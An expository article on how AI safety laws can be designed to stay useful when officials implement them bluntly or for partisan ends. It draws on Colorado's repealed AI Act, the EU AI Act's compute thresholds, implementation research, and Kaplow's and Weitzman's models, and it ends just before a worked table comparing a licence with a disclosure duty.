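# Designing AI safety policies that survive coarse and politicized implementation

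## From a safety proposal to an enforced rule

AI safety policy consists of the laws, executive orders and agency practices that governments use to try to limit the harm artificial intelligence may cause. The harms range from biased decisions about jobs and loans to catastrophes, such as an attack with a biological weapon designed with an AI model's help. In *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for the Institute for Law & AI, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) report that state lawmakers in the United States introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150.

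Many proposals depend on getting a detail right, such as the size of model a duty applies to or the date it starts. The people who carry out a policy often change those details. Implementation is coarse when they use simpler or blunter settings than the designers intended, and politicized when they carry out, alter or block the policy to suit a party or faction instead of its stated purpose. A robust policy keeps most of its benefit and does little harm across the ways officials are likely to implement it.

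### The stages, and what can go missing at each

A proposal usually passes through drafting, amendment, signature, rulemaking and enforcement. After it is signed, a court may suspend it or the legislature may repeal it. Colorado's 2024 AI Act went through most of these steps within two years. The act dealt with discrimination rather than catastrophic risk, but a frontier-safety bill has to go through the same process.

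Drafters must replace a goal with words that a court can apply. Colorado's goal was fair treatment by automated systems that help decide who gets a job, a mortgage or a university place. According to *Mapping AI Policy*, researchers have produced at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of them incompatible. Colorado's drafters settled on a duty of "reasonable care" to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, meaning automated output that disfavours them by race, sex or another protected characteristic. Legislators also have a political reason to write broad bills, since one high-profile "AI bill" can earn more credit with voters than several narrow ones.

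Bargaining over amendments can change the numbers in a rule. The European Union's main AI law, the AI Act, requires companies to mark AI-generated content, and in 2026 the EU's institutions negotiated how long existing systems should have to comply. The Commission, which proposes EU laws, and the Council, which represents the member governments, wanted a deadline of 2 February 2027. Parliament wanted 2 November 2026. They settled on 2 December 2026, a date none of them had proposed, in a last-minute deal, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

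A governor can veto a bill, as Virginia's did with one similar to Colorado's, or sign it and still seek changes. Colorado's bill passed the House by 41 votes to 22, largely along party lines, as reported in The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed it in May 2024 while asking industry and others to "fine tune the provisions" before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024). Negotiations continued during the waiting period, and in August 2025 a special session of the legislature postponed the start from February to June 2026.

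The AI company xAI challenged Colorado's AI law in court on 9 April 2026. Two weeks later the US Justice Department moved to join the suit, its first intervention in a case against a state AI regulation, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). On 27 April a federal magistrate judge suspended enforcement. The state's attorney general had agreed to the pause because a rewrite of the law was pending, according to LexBlog.

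Enforcement needs an official who has the legal authority, expertise and budget to act, and who is willing to do so. Although the text of Colorado's original law had not yet changed, the state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, confirmed that he would not enforce it that summer, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*.

The bill that repealed and replaced the 2024 Act was introduced on 1 May and signed on 14 May, with final votes of 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official record, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The new law removed the duty of care, and the 2024 Act will never take effect, as the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) explains. People harmed by an automated decision still have rights to an explanation,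 correction of wrong data and human review.

Much of what the replacement law will require in practice is still undecided. Rulemaking, in which an agency turns a statute into detailed binding rules, has begun, and the attorney general must finish the rules on those explanations by 1 January 2027, when the duties start. In October 2026 business groups were pressing him to revise his draft and allow more time, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. Until 2030 he must also give a company 60 days to fix a violation, if it can be fixed, before he takes action.

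### Statutes, executive orders and preemption

The Justice Department entered the Colorado case after a presidential instruction. Through an executive order, a president directs how federal agencies use powers that the Constitution or existing statutes already give the executive. A president can issue an order in a day, and a successor can revoke it just as quickly. For example, President Trump rescinded President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which required companies to report large computing clusters to the government. A statute needs a majority in the legislature, and it normally stays in force until a later legislature changes it or a court strikes it down.

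Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed in December 2025, set up a process for discouraging, challenging and potentially preempting (overriding with federal law) state AI laws, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*. The order cannot preempt a state law by itself. Preemption requires an act of Congress or a federal regulation authorized by one, and the Justice Department's case against Colorado relied instead on the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. Republicans in Congress had also sought a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, from the privacy advocacy group EPIC, reports that Polis, the governor who signed Colorado's law, supported the moratorium, while Weiser, the official charged with enforcing the law, joined 40 attorneys general in opposing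 the moratorium.

### Threshold, timing and message

AI proposals tend to rest on three settings that their designers want to get exactly right.

The threshold determines whom the rule covers. The most common kind is based on training compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would take about twelve days to reach that figure. The Commission also uses a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP to identify general-purpose models that generate language, according to its *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act*.

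Compute is a proxy, a measurable quantity that a rule uses in place of what legislators want to regulate. Here they wanted to reach the most advanced models, often called frontier models, and the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes 10^25 floating-point operations as an initial threshold. A threshold that is too low covers ordinary models. If developers learn to get the same abilities from less compute, dangerous models can fall below a threshold that once covered them. To address both errors, the Act lets the Commission designate a model that falls below the threshold and change the threshold by a delegated act, a measure the Commission adopts under authority that the statute gives it.

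A duty may start before anyone can comply with it. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or border control, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. But the technical standards companies were to rely on arrived late, and member states were slow to set up their authorities. According to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, these delays made the compliance burden "heavier than expected". The Commission had added to the delays by missing, for the second time, its deadline for guidance on which systems count as high-risk, as Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance* reported. The Commission proposed that the duties start only after it had confirmed that standards and compliance tools were available. The Council and Parliament refused and wrote fixed dates into the Omnibus, which entered into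 force six days before the original start date. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

A policy's message is the public account of what the policy is for. Colorado's legislature described its 2024 Act as consumer protection. The Justice Department (2026) described it as a demand that companies build "woke DEI ideology" (DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion) into their products. The department's legal objection was narrower than that slogan. It argued that the Act made companies prevent unintended differences in outcome between groups while exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity. Opponents could point to that exemption in the text, so the dispute over the message was partly a dispute over drafting. The label outlasted the Act, which was still at the centre of a federal proposal against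 state AI laws in July 2026, two months after its repeal, as Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

### Licences, reports and the point of control

Once a threshold settles whom a rule covers, the rule can require them to get a licence or to report information. Licensing forbids an activity until an authority permits it. Some researchers have proposed requiring licences for training runs above a compute threshold and having cloud companies refuse to host unlicensed runs. Reporting rules let the activity go ahead but require developers to tell an authority or the public about their models, tests or incidents, as California's SB 53 does for large frontier developers. Licensing can also arise without a licensing law, which is called de facto licensing. An agency may use a power created for another purpose, as the US Commerce Department did with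 export controls in June 2026, and developers may then need official consent in practice.

Governments must also choose where in the supply chain to act. *Mapping AI Policy* describes a chain of chip makers, cloud providers, data suppliers, model developers, companies that deploy applications, platforms and users. It argues that interventions become less precise the further upstream they are. A chip maker cannot know what its chips will compute, so an export control on advanced chips constrains medical research and climate modelling as much as weapons work. A company that runs a hiring tool knows how customers use it and can restrict one use without affecting the others.

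The blunt tools are often the easiest to use, however. Nvidia has 80 to 95 percent of the market for AI chip design, and a single firm, ASML, supplies all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that leading chip factories use, so a government can focus on watching a few companies. Precise downstream rules require monitoring many uses, and an agency without enough staff may not enforce them at all. Control over cloud computing carries a different risk, because an official who can cut off access immediately could use that power against companies the governing party dislikes.

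### Coarse and politicized implementation

Coarse implementation comes from limits of time, knowledge or legal tools. Officials may agree with a policy's purpose but lack a standard, measurement or power needed to apply it as designed. Politicized implementation comes from conflict over the purpose. The political scientist Richard Matland made a similar distinction in a 1995 review of implementation research, which sorted policies by how ambiguous they are and how much conflict they arouse. Matland called implementation "administrative" when both are low, "political" when only conflict is high, "experimental" when only ambiguity is high, and "symbolic" when both are high.

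Real cases mix the two. Europe's postponement looks mainly coarse, since the standards really were late. Colorado is harder to classify. The Justice Department's campaign was openly ideological, but Polis had asked for revisions two years earlier, and the state began trying to amend the law before Trump's order. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) reported that Senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, called the first "pretty aggressive". The replacement won far more votes than the original. Federal pressure did not start the rewrite, though it may have hastened it.

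The distinction matters because a remedy for one problem can worsen the other. The natural defence against an opponent is a simple, fixed rule that leaves officials little discretion over how, when or against whom to apply it. In *The politics of bureaucratic structure*, Brown summarises the political scientist Terry Moe's explanation of why groups choose such rigidity: they cannot count on holding power after the next election, so they write detailed legislation that binds the agency's mandate and procedures. But a fixed rule stays wrong if its drafters misjudged it. A compute threshold that no agency can change prevents officials from exempting a favoured company, but it also prevents them from updating the threshold when they notice that it no longer catches dangerous models.

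Both of the EU's choices have a drawback. The Commission can amend the 10^25 figure to correct an error, but a less committed Commission could use the same power to raise the figure until few models were covered. The fixed dates for high-risk systems prevent the Commission from delaying the duties by withholding a decision. But if the standards are late again, companies will have to meet the duties without them unless legislators pass another postponement. The original date of August 2026 was also fixed, and legislators postponed it because the standards were late.

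A policy that does moderate good even with one setting wrong is therefore more robust than one that does a great deal of good with every setting right but serious harm with one wrong. Survival alone does not make a policy robust, since a law can last for decades because it requires nothing of anyone. Because the definition includes the word "likely", a designer must also judge which simplifications and which opponents to expect, and several kinds of evidence can inform that judgement.

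- Field studies of implementation show what officials do with rules they lack the time or the will to follow, and which reforms last. Most come from older fields such as welfare and schooling.
- Formal models show when a fixed rule should beat discretion, given stated assumptions. Whether the assumptions hold is a separate question.
- Natural experiments in other regulated industries can measure how firms respond to a notch, a point at which a small change in size brings a large jump in legal duties.
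- Measurements of compute thresholds show how many models a line catches and how quickly it goes out of date. They cannot show that the models above it are the dangerous ones.
- The record of AI bills reveals which provisions legislators keep, cut or postpone.
- Licensing and reporting in operation show how officials use their powers and what governments learn, though the record for AI is short.
- Opinion experiments isolate the effect of a message or a party cue, a signal from a party or its leader that voters use in forming their own view. They measure answers to a survey, which may not predict votes.
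- The dispute over whether a badly run safety law is worse than none concerns the baseline. Some of it turns on facts about enforcement, and some on how much weight to give a rare catastrophe against everyday costs.

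## Field studies of how laws are carried out and which reforms last

Most of what researchers know about how officials carry out laws comes from fields much older than AI. The best-known study follows a jobs programme in Oakland, California, that failed despite having money, local goodwill and almost no organized opposition. Party conflict cannot explain the failure, so the case isolates the ordinary difficulty of getting many separate bodies to act together.

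### The Oakland jobs programme

In 1966 the Economic Development Administration (EDA), a federal agency, promised Oakland about $23 million in grants and loans and expected about 3,000 jobs to follow. *The EDA in Oakland* (O'Toole, 2011) describes the central plan, in which the agency would pay for a hangar and a terminal, and a private company would lease the terminal, then expand and hire minority workers. Three years later the agency had spent about $3 million, and almost no construction had taken place.

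Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky, political scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, published their account of the programme as *Implementation* in 1973. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine (1973) reports that the book drew on hundreds of interviews over four years, and contrasts its verdict with the hopeful impression left by a 1968 book on the same programme. Pressman and Wildavsky blamed causes "of a prosaic and everyday character" rather than sabotage. Many participants had to approve each stage and then keep to their agreements. O'Toole disputes their claim to have founded a field, since they ignored nearly all the existing work in public administration, but most later research on implementation cites them.

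Much of the book's influence comes from a calculation. Pressman and Wildavsky counted 30 decision points at which the programme could continue only if people agreed on something. Several participants often had to consent at the same point, and Pressman and Wildavsky called each separate consent a clearance, for a total of 70. If every clearance is necessary and each is granted independently with the same probability *p*, the programme's chance of getting through all of them is *p*^70. That chance is about 49% if *p* is 99%, under 3% if *p* is 95%, and about 0.06%, or one in 1,600, if *p* is 90%.

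The same calculation applies to any law that needs many bodies to act. The EU's AI Act relies on authorities in 27 member states. If each state independently had a 95% chance of setting up its authority on time, the chance that all 27 would do so would be about 25%. The EU cited delays in setting up these authorities as one reason for postponing the act's rules for high-risk AI systems.

Contemporary Thinkers' *Implementation*, a summary of the book, says the book concludes with surprise that federal programmes "are ever implemented". Many are, so the formula must leave something out. The political scientist Elinor Bowen replied in 1982 that it leaves out persistence, because someone who hears "no" can ask again. If each request has a 90% chance of success, independent of the others, two requests both fail 1% of the time, so a second try raises the chance of success at each step from 90%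 to 99%. Over 70 steps, that raises the programme's chance of success from 0.06% to 49%, and a third try at each step would raise it to 93%.

Bowen also questioned whether the steps are independent. One participant's approval can make the next more willing to approve, which Bowen called a bandwagon. If the first ten clearances have a 90% chance each and their success raises the chance of each of the other sixty to 99.9%, the programme has about a 33% chance of getting them all. Supporters can also settle several clearances in one negotiation, or drop the parts of a policy that need the most approvals. But a prominent refusal can make other participants more likely to refuse. And a governor who refuses on principle will probably refuse the second request too, so persistence works much better against delay, confusion and indifference than against opposition.

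The probabilities in these calculations are assumptions, since nobody in Oakland measured how often participants agreed. In *Improbable Implementation* (1989), Alexander therefore tested the model's sensitivity, reviewed the evidence for its range of probabilities, and checked whether it fits implementation in general.

The original formula also assumes that a programme achieves nothing unless everyone agrees, which is truer of a bridge than of most regulation. Suppose a legislature splits a policy with 70 clearances into seven parts that each need ten and that each do some good alone. If each clearance has a 90% chance of being granted, each part has a 35% chance of getting through. The chance that all seven get through is still 0.06%, but the chance that at least one does is 95%. A package of AI duties would benefit from the same structure. For example, whistleblower protections could take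 effect even if the agency had not finished its testing rules.

### Officials who ration their attention

Even after every participant has agreed to a rule, someone has to apply it to particular cases. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, Lipsky (1980) studied teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal directly with the public and have wide discretion over what people receive. Lipsky argued that the routines these workers invent to cope with their jobs "effectively become the public policies they carry out".

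Lipsky starts from working conditions. Resources are short, and demand for a free service tends to grow with supply. Goals are vague or contradictory, and supervisors cannot easily measure good work. Lipsky assumes that most workers try to do a good job in some way, but they cannot treat every case individually, so they process people in categories. They use routines to ration services, to control clients and reduce uncertainty, to save their own time and energy, and to manage the consequences of the routines themselves.

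Lipsky records some blunt rationing, such as a New York City welfare office that closed its doors at noon because it already had as many Medicaid applicants as its staff could process that day. Other methods are harder to see. Police officers delayed reporting that they had finished a call until they had caught up on paperwork. Some agencies accepted complaints only in writing, which discouraged both frivolous and serious complainants. New York scrutinized claims more closely and demanded more documents, which cut the acceptance rate for new cases at seven welfare centres by 17%.

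Agencies can also ration services through information, which makes official statistics hard to interpret. In a survey of Detroit residents, barely 1% said they needed a lawyer for a domestic matter. Yet about 40% of the clients of legal aid and neighbourhood law offices had first come for help with domestic problems. People recognized the need once an office offered to meet it. Similarly, an AI agency that receives few incident reports could wrongly conclude that incidents are rare, when developers or users might not know what to report or where.

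Routines can also reverse a policy's purpose without anyone intending it. In the late 1960s the life insurance industry pledged money for poor black neighbourhoods, but staff processed the loan applications in the usual way and so favoured people who could already get credit. Draft boards applied general rules in ways that favoured men from richer families. Other routines improve on the official policy. Police officers used to overlook the illegal opening of fire hydrants on hot days, and some departments later handed out spray caps so residents could use them legally.

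An AI office with few staff and many long safety documents to review would be under similar pressure. It could check that each document had the required headings without examining the quality of the tests. The Russell Sage Foundation, which published Lipsky's book, lists "rubberstamping" applications among the practices he describes. Lipsky drew examples from many services to show common tendencies and warned readers to expect exceptions, so a policy designer cannot learn from the book how often such routines appear. Many of the clients Lipsky described were poor and had no alternative provider, whereas a frontier developer has lawyers and usually knows more about its model than the official does. Regulators may therefore cope by deferring to the company rather than making it wait.

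### Ambiguity and conflict

Pressman and Wildavsky began with a decision in Washington and traced it downwards, while Lipsky began with the workers. By the mid-1980s researchers had divided into "top-down" and "bottom-up" schools. Sabatier (1986) compared their strengths and weaknesses in *Top-Down and Bottom-Up Approaches to Implementation Research*. He had helped develop a top-down list of conditions for success, including clear and consistent objectives, an adequate theory of how the policy would work, committed officials and continuing support from interest groups. He conceded that the emphasis on clear objectives had been a mistake, because few programmes have them.

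Matland reconciled the schools by arguing that each describes a different kind of policy. He sorted policies into four types, by whether ambiguity and conflict are high or low, and gave each type its own explanation of why implementation succeeds or fails.

In administrative implementation, ambiguity and conflict are both low, and the result depends on resources. Matland's example is the World Health Organization's campaign to eradicate smallpox, which had a clear aim and a clear means, the vaccine. The AI Act's duty to notify the European Commission when a model's training compute passes 10^25 FLOP fits this category. The developer can estimate the compute, and sending the notice takes little effort. If notices don't arrive, the likely reasons are that developers overlooked the duty or that the Commission had too few staff to follow up.

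Implementation is political when a policy is clear but strongly opposed. Matland's example is busing, in which courts ordered school districts to transport children between neighbourhoods to end racial segregation. Everyone understood the orders, but many people resisted them. *Policies that Succeed and Programs that Fail* (Zahariadis and Exadaktylos, 2016), a study of Greek higher education, explains that political power determines the outcome in such cases. A licence for every training run above a fixed compute threshold would fall into this category, because the requirement would be clear but the industry and political parties would fight over it. More guidance from the agency would not settle that dispute. The law would need penalties and a coalition strong enough to keep them in place.

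Matland expects experimental implementation when people accept a policy's aim but do not know how to achieve it. Results then vary from place to place according to local conditions and who takes part, as they did in Head Start, the American preschool programme. A duty to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon fits this description, because few people object to the purpose but experts disagree about which tests would reveal the danger. Requiring one method too early could write a poor test into law, while leaving each developer to choose could produce results that nobody can compare. *Ambiguity and conflict in policy implementation*, which applies Matland's model to a health programme in England, finds a similar tension between local development and central direction, including over which should come first.

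In the last cell, symbolic implementation, ambiguity and conflict are both high, and the strength of local coalitions shapes the outcome. Matland's example is the community action agencies of the 1960s, which were supposed to fight poverty with the "maximum feasible participation" of the poor, a phrase that local groups interpreted in their own interest. Colorado's 2024 duty of "reasonable care" against algorithmic discrimination fits here because people disputed both its meaning and its purpose. The duty never took effect, so it cannot be used to test Matland's prediction about local coalitions.

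A duty can also move from one of Matland's cells to another while its text stays the same. If a party leader denounces compute reporting as an attack on American industry, an administrative task becomes a political one. Drafters can't always avoid conflict by writing more clearly. Matland observed that vague goals often help a bill pass because people who disagree can each read their own aims into it. Clarifying those goals, he noted, can bring the disagreement into the open. Precision therefore helps most when conflict is already low or when supporters have enough power to win.

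### What happens to reforms after enactment

A law that officials carry out well in its first year can still lose its content later. In the 2008 book *Reforms at Risk*, Patashnik followed American reforms that had looked like successes when they passed, in taxes, farm subsidies, airlines, pollution permits, the welfare state and government purchasing. Most of these reforms served the general public but lacked strong support from organized interests, which is also true of many AI safety proposals.

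The Tax Reform Act of 1986, which both parties supported, removed many special deductions and cut the top rate of income tax from 50% to 28%. But the same congressional committees still wrote tax law, the same lobbyists still asked them for favours, and both had the same incentives as before. Congress raised the top rate to 31% from 1991 and to 39.6% in 1993, and over the years it added new deductions and credits.

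Airline deregulation, by contrast, lasted. Until 1978 the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which routes American airlines could fly and what they could charge. The Airline Deregulation Act phased out those powers, and the board closed at the end of 1984. New airlines entered, while older ones reorganized their routes around hub airports. Many carriers later went bankrupt, and passengers complained about service, but Congress did not restore the old system. Restoring it would have required a new agency and upset companies that had built their business around free entry. Patashnik argues that a lasting reform destroys the existing "policy subsystem", the network of agencies, committees and interest groups that ran the old policy, and changes the politics that follow.

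The 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act capped sulphur dioxide from power plants and gave the plants' owners allowances that they could sell or save. Owners who had cut pollution early held valuable allowances, so they had a reason to defend the emissions trading programme. But durable support in Congress did not protect the programme's design from courts and agencies. After Patashnik's book appeared, a court ruling and new federal pollution rules drove the price of allowances close to zero by 2012. The cap remained in law, but the market had lost most of its purpose.

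The Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act is a counterexample to a simple reading of Patashnik's thesis. Beneficiaries defend a law when they notice the benefit and think it is worth what they pay. The act protected older Americans against very large medical bills, so it had millions of identifiable beneficiaries. But it charged the wealthier among them a new tax before all the benefits had started, and they protested. Congress passed the act in 1988 and repealed most of it in 1989.

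Kelman (2008) concludes in *How to sustain reforms* that reforms last best when they change institutions or the way government makes policy. Kelman led the government purchasing reforms of the 1990s, one of the cases the book discusses.

Selected cases like these can show that a sequence of events is possible and how it happened, but not how often it happens. The Oakland case shows that goodwill and money are not enough, and the airline case shows how new investments changed what companies wanted from government. But Pressman and Wildavsky chose one disappointing programme and did not compare it with a similar one that worked. Tax policy and airline policy also differ in many ways besides what happened to the old institutions. For instance, every Congress has to raise revenue, so legislators have a reason to reopen the tax code that doesn't apply to airline routes. Causation may also run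 the other way, with politicians feeling able to abolish an agency such as the Civil Aeronautics Board only when its support has already collapsed.

### Survival across many programmes

Statistical studies avoid some of these problems by starting from a full list of laws or programmes and recording what became of each. Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell did this in 2010 for every federal domestic programme that Congress established between 1971 and 2003. They found that Congress regularly restructured, resized and eliminated programmes, and that programmes were at greater risk when the party balance in Congress moved away from that of the Congress that created them.

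In an interview with the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, Patashnik put the annual risk that Berry and colleagues found at 4 to 5% during a programme's first ten years, counting both programmes that died and those that "mutated" into something else. If the risk is the same each year, between 34% and 40% of programmes die or mutate within a decade. Some AI policies have ended sooner, such as President Biden's 2023 executive order, which lasted less than fifteen months. The programme figures do not apply directly to an executive order, though, because they cover only programmes that Congress established.

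In *Political Learning from Rare Events* (2004), Carpenter and Lewis built a mathematical model that predicts how an agency's risk of being abolished changes with age. Because abolishing an agency is costly and hard to reverse, politicians wait until they have learned how well it performs. The risk therefore starts low, rises as evidence accumulates and falls again for agencies that have performed well. This differs from the economist Anthony Downs's 1967 claim that the older a bureau is, the less likely it is to die. On this model, a new AI safety agency has a short period in which to produce results that its overseers can see, and an early failure could do lasting harm to its reputation.

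Congress rarely repeals major laws outright, so studies of their durability usually look at amendment. In *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, Maltzman and Shipan (2008) estimated what made significant laws passed by Congress more or less likely to be amended later. Laws passed by diverse coalitions were less durable than laws passed by strong, unified ones. Congress amended laws sooner if they had passed under divided government, when different parties controlled the presidency and Congress. Ideological distance between the House and the Senate at the time of passage also affected durability, as did later political conditions, court decisions and features of the law itself.

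This result goes against the common advice to seek broad support. One explanation is that members of a diverse coalition have to compromise, so each has something it would like to change later, while a unified majority can write the law it wants and make it hard to undo. But Berry and colleagues found that programmes suffer when the balance between the parties shifts, and a majority that passes a law alone may lose the next election. Both findings can hold, because a party-line law can be well protected at first and exposed later, while legislators may often amend a compromise without trying to abolish it. Colorado's replacement AI law, which passed almost unanimously, could therefore change again even if few people oppose it.

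Both studies also measure something different from what a safety designer wants to know. Maltzman and Shipan count amendments that strengthen a law together with those that weaken it, but amending a compute threshold may be what keeps the law useful. The other study lists which programmes survived and which ended, which doesn't show whether officials in a surviving programme have quietly stopped doing the part that mattered.

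Repeal campaigns also show what protects a law. *Intensity, Geography, and Time* (Mayhew and Yan, 2025) examines three major repeal drives in American history, including the campaigns against Prohibition and against section 14(b) of the Taft–Hartley Act. The country repealed Prohibition within fourteen years, although it was part of the Constitution, the hardest kind of American law to undo. Section 14(b) lets states ban contracts that require workers to join or pay a union. The House voted to repeal it in 1965, but opponents blocked the bill in the Senate. Several states had already passed such bans, so repeal would have overridden policies that their senators had reason to defend.

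### Design lessons that recur

Four features come up repeatedly in this research, although none is an unqualified good.

A legal duty takes effect more easily when it needs few approvals. A law that sets a working minimum in its own text, such as a requirement to publish a safety plan by a certain date, needs fewer approvals than one that depends on later standards, guidance and a new agency. Some legislators add approvals deliberately, as predicted by theories that an agency's opponents help design it. But requiring approval can also stop an official from misusing a power, so it makes sense to let a publication duty start automatically while requiring a second signature before anyone can shut down a company's model.

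Clear tasks matter more than clear goals. Sabatier's concession suggests that a legislature will seldom agree on the ultimate purpose of AI safety, and Matland's work suggests that pressing it to agree may lose the bill its majority. Members who disagree about catastrophic risk can still agree that a developer must report a stolen model within a fixed number of days, and an official can check whether the developer did so without deciding what counts as safe.

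Funded capacity has to mean people who can do the work, since Oakland had a large appropriation and still built almost nothing. A bigger budget may also attract more cases, as Lipsky observed, which leaves each official as hurried as before. A designer should therefore ask what a rule would achieve if the agency had half the staff it expected. Documents that companies must publish would still have some value because journalists, researchers and rivals can read them, while confidential reports would have almost none if no official had time to open them.

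The hardest thing to build into an AI safety law is a group of beneficiaries who will defend it. People who avoid a catastrophe because of a safety rule never learn that they did, so they don't lobby to keep the rule. Patashnik's cases suggest that companies can partly take on this role once they have invested in complying. A developer that has already paid for testing and security may want its competitors to have to do the same, and independent auditors would want to keep their contracts. But these defenders will look after their own interests. An established developer may support a licence mainly because it keeps smaller rivals out, and auditors may defend a test long after researchers have shown that it misses the danger.

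## Formal models of rules that will be set wrongly or run by opponents

Anyone who drafts a safety law has to decide how much to settle in the text and how much to leave to the people who will apply it. Economists and political scientists have built formal models of that choice. Drafters can use them to work out what follows if officials misjudge a threshold or opponents take over an agency with a given probability, and to see which assumptions a recommendation depends on. They need other evidence to estimate how often either happens.

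### Rules and standards

In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal scholar Louis Kaplow (1992) distinguishes the two kinds of law by when their content is set. The content of a rule, such as a speed limit, is set before anyone acts. Most of the content of a standard, such as a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed, is set afterwards, when an enforcer judges what a driver did. The AI Act's presumption about models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is a rule, while Colorado's 2024 duty of "reasonable care" was a standard.

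Rules usually cost more to write than standards, because lawmakers have to do the research in advance, but they cost less to use, because people need less advice on what the law requires and enforcers don't have to work out the answer case by case. The choice depends partly on how often the same question comes up. If a detailed rule costs $1 million more to write than a standard and saves $10,000 each time someone applies it, it pays for itself after 100 cases. Speed limits are applied far more often than that. A rule on how to test frontier models might not reach 100 cases, since only a few companies train them and the tests may be out of date first.

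People are also more likely to obey a law if they can easily find out what it requires. A developer that can't tell what counts as reasonable testing may test too little or abandon a harmless product.

Critics often say that rules catch harmless conduct and miss harmful conduct. Kaplow attributes this problem largely to simplicity, which he separates from the choice between rules and standards. A rule can combine a model's training compute with its test results and number of users, while a court applying a standard can look at only one of those facts. So a drafter who dislikes a blunt compute threshold can write a more detailed rule instead of handing the question to an agency. However, a more detailed rule takes more research and gives lobbyists more places to insert exemptions.

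Kaplow compares rules and standards on cost and information, so his comparison doesn't address hostile enforcers. A standard lets a conscientious official use what researchers have learned since the law passed, but it also lets a partisan official decide after the event that a disfavoured company's testing was unreasonable, or that everyone's testing was fine. Rulemaking partly solves this problem. The agency sets the specific requirements after the legislature has voted but before developers have to act, so developers get advance notice, though legislators give up some control.

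### Prices and quantities

A planner who wants less of a harmful activity can limit its amount or charge for it. Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) compares the two methods when the planner is unsure of the costs. If the planner knew everything, both would give the same result, because every limit has a matching price. They differ only when the planner must set the limit or price before learning the true costs and cannot change it for a while.

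Let *q* be the amount of something good, such as clean air. Producing it costs *C*(*q*) and brings benefits worth *B*(*q*). Each extra unit costs more than the last one and is worth less. Weitzman's formula for the advantage of a price over a quantity is

Δ ≈ σ²B″/(2C″²) + σ²/(2C″)

Here Δ is the expected net benefit under the best price minus that under the best quantity. σ² is the variance of the planner's error about marginal cost (the cost of one more unit). C″ is the rate at which marginal cost rises as *q* grows, and it is positive. B″ is the rate at which marginal benefit changes as *q* grows, and it is negative because each extra unit is worth less than the one before.

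If marginal cost is α higher than expected, a firm that faces a fixed price cuts its output by α/C″. The first term is negative because these swings in output reduce the average benefit. The second term is the money the firm saves by producing less when production is expensive and more when it is cheap. Adding the terms shows that Δ has the same sign as B″ + C″. With σ² = 4, C″ = 1 and B″ = −0.5, Δ is +1 and the price is better. If B″ is −3 instead, Δ is −4 and the quantity is better.

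A price therefore suits cases where the benefit of one more unit stays roughly constant. Weitzman (2018), in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*, gives carbon dioxide as an example. The emissions of a five- or ten-year period are a tiny fraction of the carbon dioxide already in the air, so the benefit of cutting one more tonne hardly changes, and a tax has a strong advantage over a cap. A quantity suits cases where missing the target is very harmful. The 1974 article gives the example of a rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft flights. Offering a price per flight would attract the cheapest planes, but possibly too few of them. Weitzman also noticed that, in the formula, a price can do disastrously worse than a quantity in many circumstances, whereas the reverse requires an unusual combination of values.

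Supporters of a hard limit on training compute can make several arguments here. If danger jumps once models reach a certain ability, the benefit of limiting compute changes sharply around that level. Weitzman found that prices gain most when many producers have independent costs, but there are few frontier developers, and they use similar chips and methods, so their costs probably rise and fall together. He adds in a footnote that quantities do better when marginal costs and marginal benefits tend to be high at the same time. That could well be true of AI, since the models that are most expensive to give up may also be the most dangerous.

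But the formula does not establish that a compute limit is the right policy. Weitzman assumes that the planner directly controls what matters, whereas compute is only a proxy for it, and becomes a less reliable one as developers learn to do more with less compute. Regulators also don't know where the jump in danger is, if there is one. If it is equally likely to lie at any order of magnitude between 10^25 and 10^28 FLOP, the expected benefit of a stricter limit rises steadily across that range, with no sharp bend at which to set the limit.

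The closest equivalent of Weitzman's price would be a tax on each unit of compute, whereas a graduated duty, which adds reporting and testing requirements as models get larger, raises the cost of size in steps. A developer just below a step has a reason to stay there, as firms in other regulated industries sometimes do. Combining prices with quantity limits may be better than using either alone. Weitzman points out that a fixed price with a floor and a ceiling on quantities must beat both in expected welfare, because each is a special case of the combination. This supports graduated duties over most of the range with a hard limit at the extreme, provided that a competent planner chooses all the settings. But a combination also has more settings for a careless or hostile official to get wrong.

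Weitzman left politics out of the formula but raised it in a footnote to the 1974 article. If an executive agency sets prices and the legislature sets quantities, prices will be more flexible, but the agency may be more likely to give in to special interests.

### A worked comparison of a licence and a disclosure duty

A table of losses can include the hostile official whom the economic models leave out. Suppose a legislature must choose between a finely tuned licence for training runs above a compute threshold and a tiered disclosure duty, under which developers of larger models must publish more about their tests and safeguards. The losses below combine the harm AI does with the costs of the policy, and the numbers are invented.

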